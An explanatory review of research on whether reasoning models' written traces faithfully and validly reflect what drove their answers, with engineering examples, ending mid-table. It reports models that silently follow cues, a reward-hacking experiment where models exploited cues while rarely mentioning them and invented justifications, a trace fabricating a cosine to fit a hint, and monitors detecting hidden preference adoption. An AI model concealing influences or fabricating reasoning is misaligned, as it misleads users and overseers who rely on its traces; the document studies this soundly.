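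Some of the 60 answers would have moved to the cued option even without the cue, because a model can answer the same question differently on two occasions. Each question also has two wrong options that are neither the original answer nor the cued one, and the number of answers that moved to those gives a rough estimate of how many. If 20 answers did, or 10 per option, then about 10 of the 60 probably reached the cued option by chance. Excluding those 10, and assuming that none of their traces mentioned the cue, the rate rises to 24 / 50, or 48%.

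Researchers can also design the test so that chance matters less. *CRoS* (2026) evaluates models on open-ended questions, where a model is unlikely to guess the cued answer, and keeps only the questions that the model answers correctly without the cue. In *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026) assumed that a model used the cue if it chose the cued option, without comparing answers with and without the cue. To check this assumption, they looked at all the wrong answers and found that 76% to 87% were the cued option. If the cue had no effect, each of the three wrong options would make up about a third of the wrong answers.

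None of these versions detects a cue that influences the model without changing its answer. For example, a stock list might stop a model from considering a better bar that it would otherwise have mentioned as an alternative.

### Anthropic's 2025 study

The most widely cited figures come from a 2025 study in which Anthropic gave cues to two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and read their raw traces. Newer models have since replaced both. Some cues were fairly neutral, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours a certain answer, or made-up metadata containing the answer. Others were more troubling, such as a message saying the model had gained unauthorised access to a system and the correct answer was A. The cues pointed to correct answers in some cases and incorrect ones in others.

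On average across all kinds of cue, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the cue in 25% of the cases where it used one, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. For the group of cues that included unauthorised access, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. Traces that left out the cue were substantially longer on average than those that mentioned it, so brevity does not explain the omission. Mention rates also tended to be lower on harder questions.

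These rates are low, but *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models mentioned cues more often than models without reasoning training, even after a correction for false positives.

Anthropic expected a model that relied more on its trace to also disclose more in it. To test this, researchers trained an earlier version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on hard mathematics and coding problems, rewarding only correct results. The acknowledgement rate at first rose by a relative 63% on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, and 41% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. It then levelled off, and much more training did not raise it above 28% on MMLU or 20% on GPQA.

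Another experiment rewarded models for choosing the wrong answers that the cues pointed to. This is a form of reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward without doing the intended task. The models learned to exploit the cues in over 99% of cases, but in most test settings they mentioned them less than 2% of the time. They often invented a justification instead. When a cue pointed to fish as a cause of cancer, the model wrote a long argument for that answer and never mentioned the cue.

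Anthropic acknowledged that the scenarios were contrived and that multiple-choice quizzes differ from real work. The questions were also easy enough for the models to answer without a reasoning trace. On a harder task, a model might have to write down the information it uses, which would make omissions less common. A long structural calculation may be such a task, but choosing between two pipe materials probably is not.

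### Twelve open-weight models

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models with 7 to 685 billion parameters. Each model answered 498 questions from MMLU and GPQA, once without a cue and once with each of six cues, all pointing to a wrong answer. Young counted a model as influenced if its answer changed to the cued one, without subtracting changes that might have happened anyway. The five text cues produced 10,276 influenced answers. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether each trace acknowledged that the answer depended on the cue.

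By this measure, the models acknowledged the cue in 69.7% of cases. ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash had the lowest rate, 39.7%, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale the highest, 89.9%. Model size explained very little of the variation between models (R² = 0.07). For example, two 32-billion-parameter models, OLMo-3.1-32B-Think and QwQ-32B, had rates of 81.0% and 56.3%. The length of the trace did not predict the rate either.

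The kind of cue made a large difference. The last column below gives the rates from another method, which searches for telltale phrases and passes the remaining traces to three other language models.

| Cue | What it tells the model | Influenced answers | Acknowledged, by Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, by phrase search and three judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | It chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
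| Sycophancy | A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Metadata | Tags in the question contain this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| Grader | The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Unethical | Someone obtained this answer from the key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

An engineer's prompt may well contain last month's recommendation or a remark that a senior colleague would use the 20 × 50 mm bar, but it is unlikely to contain a stolen answer key. The recommendation and the remark most resemble the consistency and sycophancy cues, which models acknowledged least often, according to Claude Sonnet 4.

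DeepSeek-R1's acknowledgement rate was 74.8% in Young's study, compared with 39% in the Anthropic study. Young suggests three possible reasons: his cues were more explicit, the provider may have updated the model, and his judge used a broader definition of acknowledgement. The higher figure is therefore not good evidence that models have become more likely to acknowledge what influenced their answers.

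How often a model acknowledges a cue may also depend on whether the cue helps. Cornish and Rogers (2025), in *Examining the Faithfulness of Deepseek R1’s Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logic puzzles. It acknowledged a strong harmful cue in 94.6% of cases but helpful cues in fewer than 2%. Helpful cues still affected its behaviour, as it rechecked its answers significantly less often when it had one. Most notes in an engineer's files are presumably correct, so tests that use only misleading cues may overstate how often a model would acknowledge those notes. If a correct note leads a model to skip a check, the skipped check could also matter more than the failure to mention the note.

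### Cues that arrive through a tool

In these tests the cue is part of the question. An engineering agent, a model that uses tools to work through a task, also reads emails, maintenance logs and supplier documents that it retrieves. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested whether models disclose influences from such material as readily as those from the question. Their evaluation, FACE-Eval, has 5,000 prompts with a cue and 100 without.

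The cues reveal the user's preference on questions of judgement, such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees. A cue is either an explicit summary of that preference or raw emails, messages, notes or browsing history from which the model has to infer it. The same text appears either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call.

Gema and colleagues do not count a bare mention of the cue. The trace must state a decision to tailor the answer to the preference. They report three rates:

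- Cue-following rate (CFR): the share of cued answers that follow the preference.
- Verbalised commitment rate (VCR): among answers that follow it, the share whose trace states the decision to do so.
- Unverbalised adoption rate: UAR = CFR × (1 − VCR).

If 50 of 100 answers follow the preference and the traces for 30 of those 50 state the decision, CFR is 0.50, VCR is 0.60 and UAR is 0.50 × 0.40 = 0.20. The model adopted the preference without saying so in 20 of the 100 answers. To avoid counting opinions the model already held, the researchers include a case only if the model took no firm position on the same question without the cue.

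All 15 open-weight models stated the decision less often when the cue came from a tool than when it came from the user's message. The difference in VCR ranged from 0.08 for GLM 5.2 to 0.77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. The OLMo figure overstates the problem, because that model seldom followed tool cues and so had few silent adoptions. UAR was still higher for tool cues on every model, by 0.03 to 0.21. Implicit cues had a higher UAR than explicit ones in 28 of 30 comparisons.

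Difficulty understanding raw emails does not seem to fully explain the difference in VCR. When 11 of the models read the cues alone, each identified the preference correctly more than 80% of the time. Among cues that the models rated equally clear, the estimated VCR was still 0.13 to 0.14 higher for explicit ones.

As a remedy, Gema and colleagues told models to attribute every relevant piece of information to its source and explain how it shaped the answer. The gap between tool and user cues narrowed on seven models and widened on four. For four of the seven, it narrowed mainly because silent adoption from the user's message increased. Silent adoption from tools fell on GLM 5.2 and the two DeepSeek V4 models. Telling models that a system would monitor their reasoning changed the gap by at most 0.07. More reasoning effort lowered UAR on both GPT-OSS models in every condition but had no clear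 effect on DeepSeek V4 Pro.

The researchers also asked another model, GPT-5.6-Luna, to detect whether an answer had followed a preference. They scored it by AUROC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With the context, the answer and the trace, it scored between 0.71 and 0.73. Adding the trace raised the score by 0.010 to 0.019 for cues in the user's message but made no clear difference for tool cues. A weaker monitor, GPT-4o-mini, gained slightly more from the trace and improved in every condition.

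For an engineering agent, the closest equivalent might be a purchase history showing that a plant always buys one brand of pump. If the same pattern holds, the model would be less likely to mention following that history than following a user who says "we prefer this brand". The study can't establish this, because its questions concern opinions and need no long calculation. The researchers also wrote the single tool call themselves, so the model did not choose what to look up. Some tailoring is also desirable, since a good adviser would adjust to whether the user is an expert or a novice, which is one of the study's five kinds of preference.

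### What counts as a mention?

Suppose the trace in Case B had contained the sentence "The stock list includes 20 × 50 mm, so let me check that size." This mentions the list but does not give the bar's being in stock as the reason for choosing it. Nguyen and colleagues would count it as an acknowledgement because they count any mention of the cue, but *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (2025) would not, because it requires the trace to give the cue as the reason for the answer.

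Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, compared three methods of detecting acknowledgements of the cue on the same 10,276 traces. A search for 38 text patterns found them in 74.4% of traces. When three language models also examined the traces the search had missed, the figure rose to 82.6%. When Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the cue was a reason for the answer, the figure was 69.7%.

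The methods disagreed most about the professor cue. The combined search and judges accepted 883 traces that Claude Sonnet 4 rejected, and the reverse happened only twice. Young measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which removes the agreement expected by chance:

- κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance, given the share of traces each method accepted. For the professor cue, the methods agreed on 56.5% of traces, but chance would give 53.7%, so κ is only 0.06. For the grader cue, κ is 0.42, which is moderate agreement. A trace can easily mention a professor politely and then argue on other grounds, which gives judges more scope to disagree.

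The choice of method changed which models looked best. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of 12 by the combined method, with 98.9%, but seventh by Claude Sonnet 4, with 68.3%. OLMo-3.1-32B moved from ninth to third. When Gema and colleagues tried a second judge, it also changed some rankings and gave higher rates for every model, but the gaps between tool and user cues and between explicit and implicit cues remained.

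A published acknowledgement rate therefore means little without the rule used to count acknowledgements, and comparisons within one study are more reliable than comparisons between studies. Sources can also describe the same figure differently. Young treats DeepSeek-R1's 39% as its rate for sycophancy cues, whereas Anthropic reports it as the average over all kinds of cue.

### The argument that omission is only incompleteness

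Zaman and Srivastava raise a more basic objection in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*. They accept that models often fail to mention cues, but deny that this alone makes a trace unfaithful. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A language model's computation is spread across many parts of the network, whereas a trace is a single sequence of words.
2. Any written account of that computation must therefore compress it and leave things out.
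3. A trace that leaves out a cue may still describe other parts of the computation correctly.
4. The cue test looks only for the cue and does not check whether the rest of the trace is accurate.
5. Silence about a cue therefore shows that the trace is incomplete, but does not by itself show that it misrepresents the model's reasoning.

They add that the test can err in the other direction, since a trace may mention a cue that had no effect on the answer. Developers who train for mentions could then produce models whose traces reliably mention planted cues but reveal no more about anything else.

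Zaman and Srivastava first tested three small models that wrote out steps because a prompt asked them to. On the usual cue test, at least 80% of the swayed answers came with no mention of the cue. They then applied two tests from the previous section to these supposedly unfaithful cases. Replacing the steps with dots changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and the rate reached 60%. Erasing individual steps from the weights of one model, Llama-3.2-3B, changed the answer in at least half of the cases where the test could apply.

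The answers therefore often depended on the written steps, but a trace can pass both tests and still omit the cue that determined which steps the model wrote. The tests' disagreement is good evidence that "unfaithful" refers to more than one property, but weaker evidence that the traces were accurate.

Their next experiment asked whether a model that omits a cue once would mention it if it tried again. They generated 128 responses to each question, kept the n that moved to the cued answer, and counted the c that mentioned the cue. The measure faithful@k is the chance that at least one of k responses drawn from the n mentions it:

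- faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With n = 20 and c = 2, faithful@1 is 10%, faithful@8 is 65% and faithful@16 is 97%.

With the professor cue, Gemma-3-4B reached nearly 90% at k = 16, while the other two small models stayed below 50%. With cues hidden in metadata or marked by black squares, the rate barely rose with k for any of the three. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that much of the silence about the professor is compression, which a larger budget can overcome. They think it less likely that the model is only occasionally faithful and the measure picks out the lucky runs, partly because the rate rises steadily with k and does so only for some cues.

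Neither reason is very persuasive. The formula cannot give a lower value for a larger k, so the curve must rise steadily whenever any response mentions the cue. A flat curve may mean that almost none did. The budget in this experiment is also the number of attempts, not the length of a trace, so the results don't show that models ran out of space. For an engineer who reads one trace, the relevant figure is faithful@1, which is 10% in the example above, although rerunning a question several times may well reveal an unmentioned influence.

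The strongest part of their case is a mediation analysis, which measures how much of a cue's effect reaches the answer directly and how much passes through the steps. Let x be the question, x_h the question with the cue, c the original steps, c_h the steps written with the cue present but not mentioning it, and p the probability of the cued answer. Averaged over questions:

- direct effect = p(x_h, c) − p(x, c)
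- indirect effect = p(x, c_h) − p(x, c)

In the beam example, suppose the model chooses the 20 × 50 mm bar with a probability of 20% when it has no stock list and is given steps it wrote without one. Adding the list but keeping those steps raises the probability to 50%, a direct effect of 30 points. Leaving out the list but supplying the steps the model wrote after reading it raises the probability from 20% to 45%, an indirect effect of 25 points. The steps written after reading the list might start from a width of 20 mm without explaining why.

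For the professor cue, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions. The steps therefore carried part of the cue's influence even when they did not mention the cue, and were not just a justification written after the decision. The direct effect was generally the larger of the two for metadata cues, which give away the answer, while the indirect effect was generally larger for black squares. The results were less consistent for Qwen3-32B, the one reasoning model among the larger models. Its indirect effect was negative with the metadata cue, so the steps it wrote made the cued answer less likely.

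The judge that decided whether the steps mentioned a cue was unreliable. It agreed with the researchers' own labels 80% of the time, but only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. Zaman and Srivastava therefore repeated the dots and erasure tests on cases where the steps did not contain the words of the cue, and their findings held.

### What does a complete account have to include?

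Barez and colleagues treat completeness as part of faithfulness, so they count a serious omission as unfaithful. Because their standard covers only critical causes, the first two premises about compression do little to weaken it. A cue that passes the test is a strong candidate for a critical cause, since the model gave a different answer without it. Naming the cue would take only a sentence, and the traces in the Anthropic study were long enough to include one.

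They also distinguish between kinds of omission. When a model adds two numbers partly by lookup but describes only carrying digits, they call the account "lossy, not false" and consider it useful if someone validates it. When a biased prompt drives the answer but the model gives other reasons in its trace, they call the trace "actively misleading". In one of their examples, a trigonometry problem came with a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote that a cosine was 0.8 and derived 4 from it. An analysis of its internal workings showed that it had started from the 4 and chosen 0.8 to fit.

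That trace presented an invented figure as the result of a calculation, which goes beyond compressing the reasoning. The engineering equivalent would be a model picking a load factor to make the user's preferred bar pass. Case B is milder because both checks were real and the model only left out why it preferred one acceptable bar to another. It seems reasonable to call the Case B trace incomplete and the invented cosine unfaithful, though a cue test alone would put both in the same category.

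Barez and colleagues reply to Zaman and Srivastava that any notable degree of unfaithfulness is still dangerous, even if cue tests overstate it. This reply concerns the consequences of unfaithfulness and does not address the claim that the tests measure something else. Much of the disagreement depends on what someone wants to use the trace for.

An engineer can use an incomplete trace to find a wrong load or correct a formula, since the mediation results suggest that steps can influence the answer even when they omit a cue. Zaman and Srivastava's view suits this use. The stricter standard of Barez and colleagues suits an audit of whether a supplier's leaflet influenced a choice of pump, because the engineer then needs the trace to include every major influence. On either view, a trace that omits the leaflet is not evidence that the leaflet had no effect.

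### Cue tests on engineering tasks

Two searches of the preprint archive arXiv found no cue test that used engineering tasks. The nearest work concerns administrative decisions. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on hiring, loan approval and university admissions. They had language models propose features of the applications that might matter, instead of choosing one cue in advance. They flagged a feature if it made a statistically significant difference to the decisions but the models did not cite it as a justification in their traces. The method found influences such as Spanish fluency and the formality of the writing. It also found gender and race, which earlier researchers had identified by hand.

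An engineering version could vary the brand on a data sheet, the user's job title or the order in which the prompt lists the materials. The results might differ from those on quizzes, because a calculation can rule out the answer a cue favours. If only one bar on the list meets both limits, a stock list is unlikely to sway a model that does the checks. If several bars pass, as in Case B, a cue could decide the choice without causing any error that a reviewer would notice.

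## Are the written steps valid when an engineering answer is correct?

Cue tests and edited traces help show where an answer came from. But an engineer reviewing a calculation usually wants to know whether the working is right, and a correct answer is not enough to show that.

Suppose a model wrongly uses the plastic section modulus again, this time on the 20 × 50 mm bar. It reports a stress of 80 MPa instead of 120 MPa. Both are below the 150 MPa limit, so the model still recommends a suitable bar. Many engineering answers are choices like this, such as a standard size or a pass/fail result, and a wide range of wrong numbers can lead to the same choice.

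Suppose a model uses every formula correctly but writes 0.5³ as 0.25. It calculates a deflection of 3.81 mm, twice the true value, and rejects the same bar. Someone who graded only the recommendations would pass the model with the wrong formula and fail this one, whose method was correct.

### Problems with a known derivation

*ENGTRACE* (Gull, Safder and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark that checks the working as well as the answer. Its 150 templates are short Python programs. Each program draws realistic values, such as a rainfall intensity and a catchment area, calculates the answer, and writes out the question and a full solution, called the gold derivation. Because the question and solution come from the same calculation, the benchmark has an exact value for every intermediate quantity.

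The templates cover chemical, electrical, civil, industrial and mechanical engineering, with 30 for each. Some vary the method as well as the numbers. In one, for example, the problem is to find the mean lifetime of a pumping system, and the reasoning depends on whether the program has placed the pumps in series or in parallel.

An error in a template would recur in every question it generates, so the researchers vetted the templates. Software ran each one 500 times and recomputed every printed calculation. Three language models then reviewed the templates, followed by three human experts per branch, who solved an example by hand before they saw its solution. The researchers had hidden four defective templates among the 30 in each branch, including one that used the wrong exponent in Manning's equation for channel flow. Every expert rejected every defective template in their branch. A majority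 of experts also rejected 15 of the 147 genuine templates that the language models had passed. All 150 genuine templates received unanimous approval after six rounds of review and revision.

The questions are text-only and resemble exam problems. A competent engineer can solve each one as stated, so the benchmark doesn't test whether a model would detect an impossible problem or an unstated assumption.

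### How EngTrace scores a reply

The benchmark has three main measures:

- Final-answer accuracy: a reply scores 1 if every required value matches, 0.5 if only some do, and 0 otherwise. A value generally matches if it is within 0.2% of the gold value or within one unit of the last digit shown.
- Milestone coverage: m = milestones reached / total milestones. A milestone is a value that the gold derivation calculates and the question does not give. Software searches the whole reply for it, with a tolerance of 0.5%, and allows for changes of unit such as metres to millimetres. If the search fails, a language model decides whether the reply obtained the value in another form.
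- Arithmetic flags: software recomputes each calculation it can read from the numbers printed in the reply, and flags any result that is not a correct rounding. It would flag 0.92979^(2/3) = 0.95300, for instance, because the result should be 0.95263.

If the beam task were in the benchmark, the milestones for the 20 × 45 mm bar might be M, Z, σ, I and δ. Case A, which checks only stress, would reach three of the five, so m would be 0.60. It would have no arithmetic flags, because every calculation it shows is correct.

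One of the paper's own examples asks for the viscosity of sulphur hexafluoride gas at 430 K and supplies the formula:

- μ = 2.6693 × 10⁻⁶ × √(M × T) / (σ² × Ω)

Here M is the molar mass in grams per mole, T the temperature, σ the diameter of a molecule in ångströms, and Ω a correction factor given in the question. The correct answer is 2.139 × 10⁻⁵ Pa·s, but the model Qwen3-235B-2507 gave 6.762 × 10⁻⁵.

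| Milestone | Gold value | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| M × T | 62,805.8 | Reached (the reply has 62.8058) |
| σ² | 26.2964 | Reached |
| Denominator, σ² × Ω | 31.28 | Reached |
| Numerator | 0.00066896 | Missing |
| Viscosity | 2.139 × 10⁻⁵ | Missing |
| Energy parameter behind Ω | 222.1 | Not needed |
| Reduced temperature behind Ω | 1.9361 | Not needed |

The final answer scores 0, and m is 3/7, or 0.43. The total includes two values that the model did not need to calculate. Without them, m would be 3/5.

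Judging by the printed numbers, the model seems to have converted grams to kilograms and ångströms to metres, although the constant in the formula requires grams and ångströms. All three credited milestones match only after allowing for those conversions, so the reply received credit for the values that made its answer wrong.

The model then divided 2.1155 × 10⁻⁵ by 3.128 × 10⁻¹⁹ and wrote 6.762 × 10⁻⁵. The true quotient is about 6.8 × 10¹³, so the arithmetic check flagged the line. That quotient is far too large for the viscosity of a gas, but the figure the model wrote differs from the correct viscosity only by a factor of about three. A reader who knows only the rough size of gas viscosities might not notice the error.

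### Correct answers with faulty working

The October 2026 version of the paper tests eleven models on 2,250 questions each. The results below are for six of them.

| Model | Final-answer accuracy | Milestone coverage | Correct answers with an arithmetic flag | Calculations read per reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.988 | 0.899 | 0.6% | 3.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.987 | 0.922 | 14.3% | 5.3 |
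| Kimi K3 | 0.980 | 0.912 | 0.7% | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.969 | 0.892 | 7.5% | 3.3 |
| Qwen3-235B-2507 | 0.899 | 0.892 | 23.2% | 10.2 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.808 | 0.812 | 14.7% | 3.8 |

The leading models score so close to the maximum that their final answers barely distinguish them. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 have almost the same final-answer accuracy, but the share of correct answers flagged for arithmetic errors is 0.6% for one and 14.3% for the other. A domain expert reviewed 189 of the flags and confirmed that 171 were real errors.

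Qwen3-235B-2507 has the highest flag rate, 23.2%, but it also shows the most arithmetic. Dividing the flag rate by the number of calculations per reply gives about 2.3 flagged replies per 100 calculations for Qwen3, 2.7 for Claude Sonnet 5 and 0.2 for DeepSeek. This rough correction suggests that Qwen3 is no more error-prone per calculation than Claude. A model could also lower its flag rate by showing less of its working, which would not help a reviewer.

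A correct answer can contain a line that looks wrong because the model carried more digits than it printed, but this accounted for only 12 of the 3,077 flags on correct answers. A reasoning model may also have found the right value in its raw trace and then written it up carelessly. EngTrace can't test this because it scores only the reply. Its prompt tells the model to set out the given values, the formulas and numbered steps, so the scored text consists of stated reasons. Careless copying from a trace can't explain the flags on Qwen3-235B-2507, which has no reasoning mode and does all its written working in the reply.

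A raw trace can still improve the steps that readers see. When Gull and colleagues turned on reasoning for GPT-5.4 mini, its accuracy rose from 0.852 to 0.969 and its milestone coverage rose by 0.058. On a smaller set of questions, arithmetic flags on its correct answers roughly halved. These gains show improved validity, but they don't show whether the derivation in the reply matches the one in the trace, so a high score on EngTrace is not evidence of faithfulness.

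Wrong answers often contain much correct working. Wrong answers from the four weakest models still included 46% to 59% of the milestones, whereas coincidental matches would produce at most 17.5%. When experts read 137 wrong answers from four models, they attributed most to calculation slips. Conceptual errors, such as a wrong formula or an invented constant, were rarer on easy problems than on harder ones. An engineer who finds a wrong figure in a routine calculation may therefore be able to correct it after checking the formulas.

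### What the checks miss

To validate the scoring, fifteen experts labelled every step in 300 replies from five other models. In correct answers, the arithmetic check and a language model that judged the remaining steps together found only 36% of the steps the experts marked as flawed. The flag rates above therefore probably understate how often a correct answer contains a faulty step.

Of the 178 flawed steps behind correct answers, 175 were calculation slips. Since the experts found so few misstated rules, the researchers planted 60 of their own. In each case they changed the rule or formula in a correct reply but left every digit alone. One reply about a water channel originally divided the flow area A by the wetted perimeter P:

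- Original: R = A / P = 6.48 / 7.5 = 0.864 m
- Altered: R = P / A = 6.48 / 7.5 = 0.864 m

The deterministic checks flagged none of the 60 altered steps. Four language models also checked them, and the best one caught 22. The altered formula doesn't affect the result in this calculation because the numbers still follow the correct rule. But an engineer who copies the formula into a spreadsheet would get 1.16 for the same channel, and a wrong result for most others.

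Milestone coverage can also give a low score to a valid solution that takes a different route from the gold derivation. One question gives the velocity of a fluid as u = −xy and v = x² − 2y² and asks for the vorticity, a measure of local rotation, at a point where x = 1.3. The gold derivation calculates two gradients at that point, 2.6 and −1.3, and subtracts the second from the first to get 3.9. A model simplified the expression to 3x and calculated 3 × 1.3 = 3.9. This solution is valid and arguably neater, but it states only one of the three milestones, so m is 1/3.

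### How an early error affects later stages

EngTrace treats milestones as a list, without accounting for how they depend on each other. Wasiq, Tawseeq and colleagues (2026) tried to account for these dependencies in *Do VLMs Reason Like Engineers?* They collected 696 problems in five subjects, including fluid mechanics and thermodynamics. Many of the problems depend on a technical diagram. They tested vision-language models, which accept images as well as text.

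The prompt asks for a solution in eight labelled stages: problem characterisation, assumptions, visual interpretation, equation selection, logical reasoning, algebra, physical interpretation and final answer. As in EngTrace, the text under examination is therefore the reply. A language model marks each stage separately, starting from 10 and deducting 2 points for a minor error, 4 for a moderate one such as a unit conversion, 7 for a major one such as a wrong boundary condition, and 10 for a critical one. The raw score Y for stage t is:

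- Y_t = max(0, 10 − total penalties)

Wasiq and colleagues then reduce this score if the stages it depends on, called its parents, went badly:

- S_t = Y_t × (average of S_p / 10 over all parent stages p)

Suppose a model assumes that a wall holds the beam at both ends, when in fact one end is free. It then chooses the right equations for the beam it has imagined and makes no slip in the algebra. If each stage has one parent and nothing went wrong before the assumptions, the scores might be:

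| Stage | Raw score (Y) | Adjusted score (S) |
|---|---|---|
| Assumptions | 3 | 3 |
| Equation selection | 10 | 3 |
| Algebra | 10 | 3 |
| Final answer | 3 | 0.9 |

The raw scores are more useful for finding the fault, because they show that it began with the assumptions. The adjusted scores show how little of the later work is usable. The formula can still score a stage too high. A stage with one perfect parent and one that scored zero keeps half its marks, although a single wrong equation can make everything after it useless.

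The researchers tested Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemini-2.5-Flash, which newer models have since overtaken. Neither averaged more than 4 out of 10 in any subject when each stage was marked separately. But when a language model marked all the stages in a single pass, Gemini-2.5-Flash received 8.0 overall. Human graders' marks differed from the staged scores by only 0.67 points on average, which suggests that the single-pass marker missed many errors. An engineer who asks a chat model to check a calculation is using something closer to the single-pass method.

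### Reasoning failures in diagnosis

A diagnosis rarely has a single correct derivation to check against, because an investigator can reach the same cause through different evidence. Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (2026), in *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, studied diagnosis in cloud software, where a fault in one component can trigger alerts in several others. They gave six open-weight models the alerts from a single fault and asked for three possible causes, each with a path showing how the fault had spread.

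The evaluation covers the reply, the intermediate text, any raw trace between thinking tags, and the model's tool calls and their results. The best model, Qwen 3 (32B), named the right component and the right type of fault among its three suggestions in at most 36% of cases on the smaller of two systems, and 9% on the larger.

Correct diagnoses often came with wrong explanations. In one set-up on the smaller system, Qwen 3 (4B) included the faulty component among its suggestions in 43% of cases, but gave a path that existed in the system in only 2%. It used the tools for exploring the system's layout in fewer than a quarter of its runs, so it was mostly guessing the paths.

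Riddell and colleagues read 170 outputs to draw up a list of 16 reasoning failures, then had GPT-5 label 3,073 records. For each failure, they compared the share of correct diagnoses when it was present (p₁) and absent (p₀):

- Risk difference: RD = p₁ − p₀
- Relative risk: RR = p₁ / p₀

If 20% of diagnoses are correct when a failure is present and 40% are correct when it is absent, the risk difference (RD) is −0.20 and the risk ratio (RR) is 0.5. The results were clearest for eight of the failures.

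| Failure | What the model does | Relation to a correct diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Settles on one cause too early | RD below −0.15, RR below 0.55 |
| Stalling | Repeats plans or reasoning without progress | RD below −0.15, RR below 0.55 |
| Arbitrary evidence selection | Picks evidence without a sensible order of priority | RD below −0.15, RR below 0.55 |
| Failure to update | Keeps a claim that later evidence contradicts | RD below −0.15, RR below 0.55 |
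| Role confusion | Treats imagined tool results as facts | Depends on the workflow |
| Excessive speculation | Speculates at length or in circles | Depends on the workflow |
| Confused provenance | Blames the component that reported the symptom | More often correct |
| Insufficient evidence | Relies on weak or unspecific evidence | More often correct |

The paper does not single out any of the other eight as a clear predictor. They are fabricated evidence, misread metrics, events in the wrong order, unsupported causal links, blaming one copy of a service without specific evidence, invalid inferences, self-contradiction and arithmetic errors. Arithmetic errors were rare in every set-up.

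Role confusion and speculation were associated with more correct diagnoses when models alternated between reasoning and using tools, but with far fewer when models had to write a plan and then carry it out. In the planning set-up, these two failures often coincided with runs that broke down. In both set-ups, models that showed these failures were much less likely to give a valid path, even when they were more likely to name the right cause.

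The last two rows of the table do not mean that weak evidence helps, because an answer could count as correct and still receive a failure label. Each model had to suggest three causes, and its diagnosis counted as correct if any of them was right. A model might identify the cause with good evidence but receive the failure label for two poor suggestions added to fill the list.

These figures are all associations. A difficult fault could make a model stall and also make it more likely to be wrong, without the stalling causing the error. The figures are still useful to someone who can read the raw trace. If a model is diagnosing a pump that keeps tripping, a reviewer can check whether it considered a second cause and revised its diagnosis when a reading contradicted the first one.

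### Designs that fail in simulation

Design tasks leave more decisions to the model. *Toward Engineering AGI* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced EngDesign, a set of 101 tasks in nine fields, such as structures, control systems and analogue circuits. A model returns a reasoning section and a design. Engineering software then simulates the design to test whether it meets the requirements, but does not check the reasoning.

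The study tested models from 2025 and earlier, so its pass rates are out of date. The best model, OpenAI's o3, passed 34.4% of the time, and no model passed any of the analogue circuit tasks. The researchers read the failed responses and labelled their errors, sometimes giving one response several labels.

| Error | Gemini-2.5-Pro | Claude-3.7-Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Missing domain knowledge | 31.9% | 30.7% |
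| Violated a stated constraint | 31.9% | 36.0% |
| Reused a textbook solution without adapting it | 15.9% | 10.5% |
| Invented equations, parameters or designs | 12.4% | 13.2% |
| Calculation error | 6.2% | 7.0% |
| Other | 1.7% | 2.6% |

Each column adds up to 100%, so these appear to be shares of all error labels, not of failed tasks. Calculation errors made up at most 9% for each of the three models examined, but they were the main cause of wrong answers in EngTrace. The studies used different models and categories, but the type of task probably explains part of the gap. An exam question largely determines the method, so arithmetic is the easiest thing to get wrong. In a design task, the model has to choose the method and keep track of every requirement. Case A's missing deflection check would count as a constraint violation here.

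Reasoning models generally did better than ordinary chat models. DeepSeek-R1 passed 25.5% of the time, compared with 17.9% for DeepSeek-v3, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet did worse with extended thinking (20.1%) than without it (22.6%). Models were also inconsistent across attempts. Of the tasks that o3 passed at least once in three attempts, it passed all three attempts on about 61%. For Gemini-2.0-Flash, the figure was 20%.

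Guo and colleagues also gave some models the simulation results and asked them to try again. On a subset of 71 tasks, o3 passed almost 60% after ten rounds. Engineers work in a similar way, and a design that passes on the tenth attempt may be usable. But the feedback covers only the design's performance, so a model can correct its numbers and still give the wrong reason they work.

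## Does a flaw noticed in the reasoning change the recommendation?

Suppose a model calculates that the free end of the 20 × 45 mm bar will sink 2.61 mm, writes that this exceeds the 2.5 mm limit, and recommends the bar anyway. The calculation is valid, and an engineer who reads all of it will see the problem, but someone who reads only the recommendation will miss it. Software that extracts only the recommendation from the reply will also leave out the warning.

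Yang and Wang (2026), in *Language Models Can Notice an Impossible Engineering Problem Yet Still Report It as Solved*, found this kind of mismatch in harder mechanics problems. They gave 14 models problems that describe physically impossible situations, then checked whether each model noticed the flaw and whether it reported it.

### Thirty problems and their flawed twins

The main test has 30 pairs of problems. One problem in each pair is valid. Its flawed twin changes a single value or assumption, which makes the situation impossible. There are six pairs of each of these kinds:

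| Problem | What the flawed twin asks the model to accept |
|---|---|
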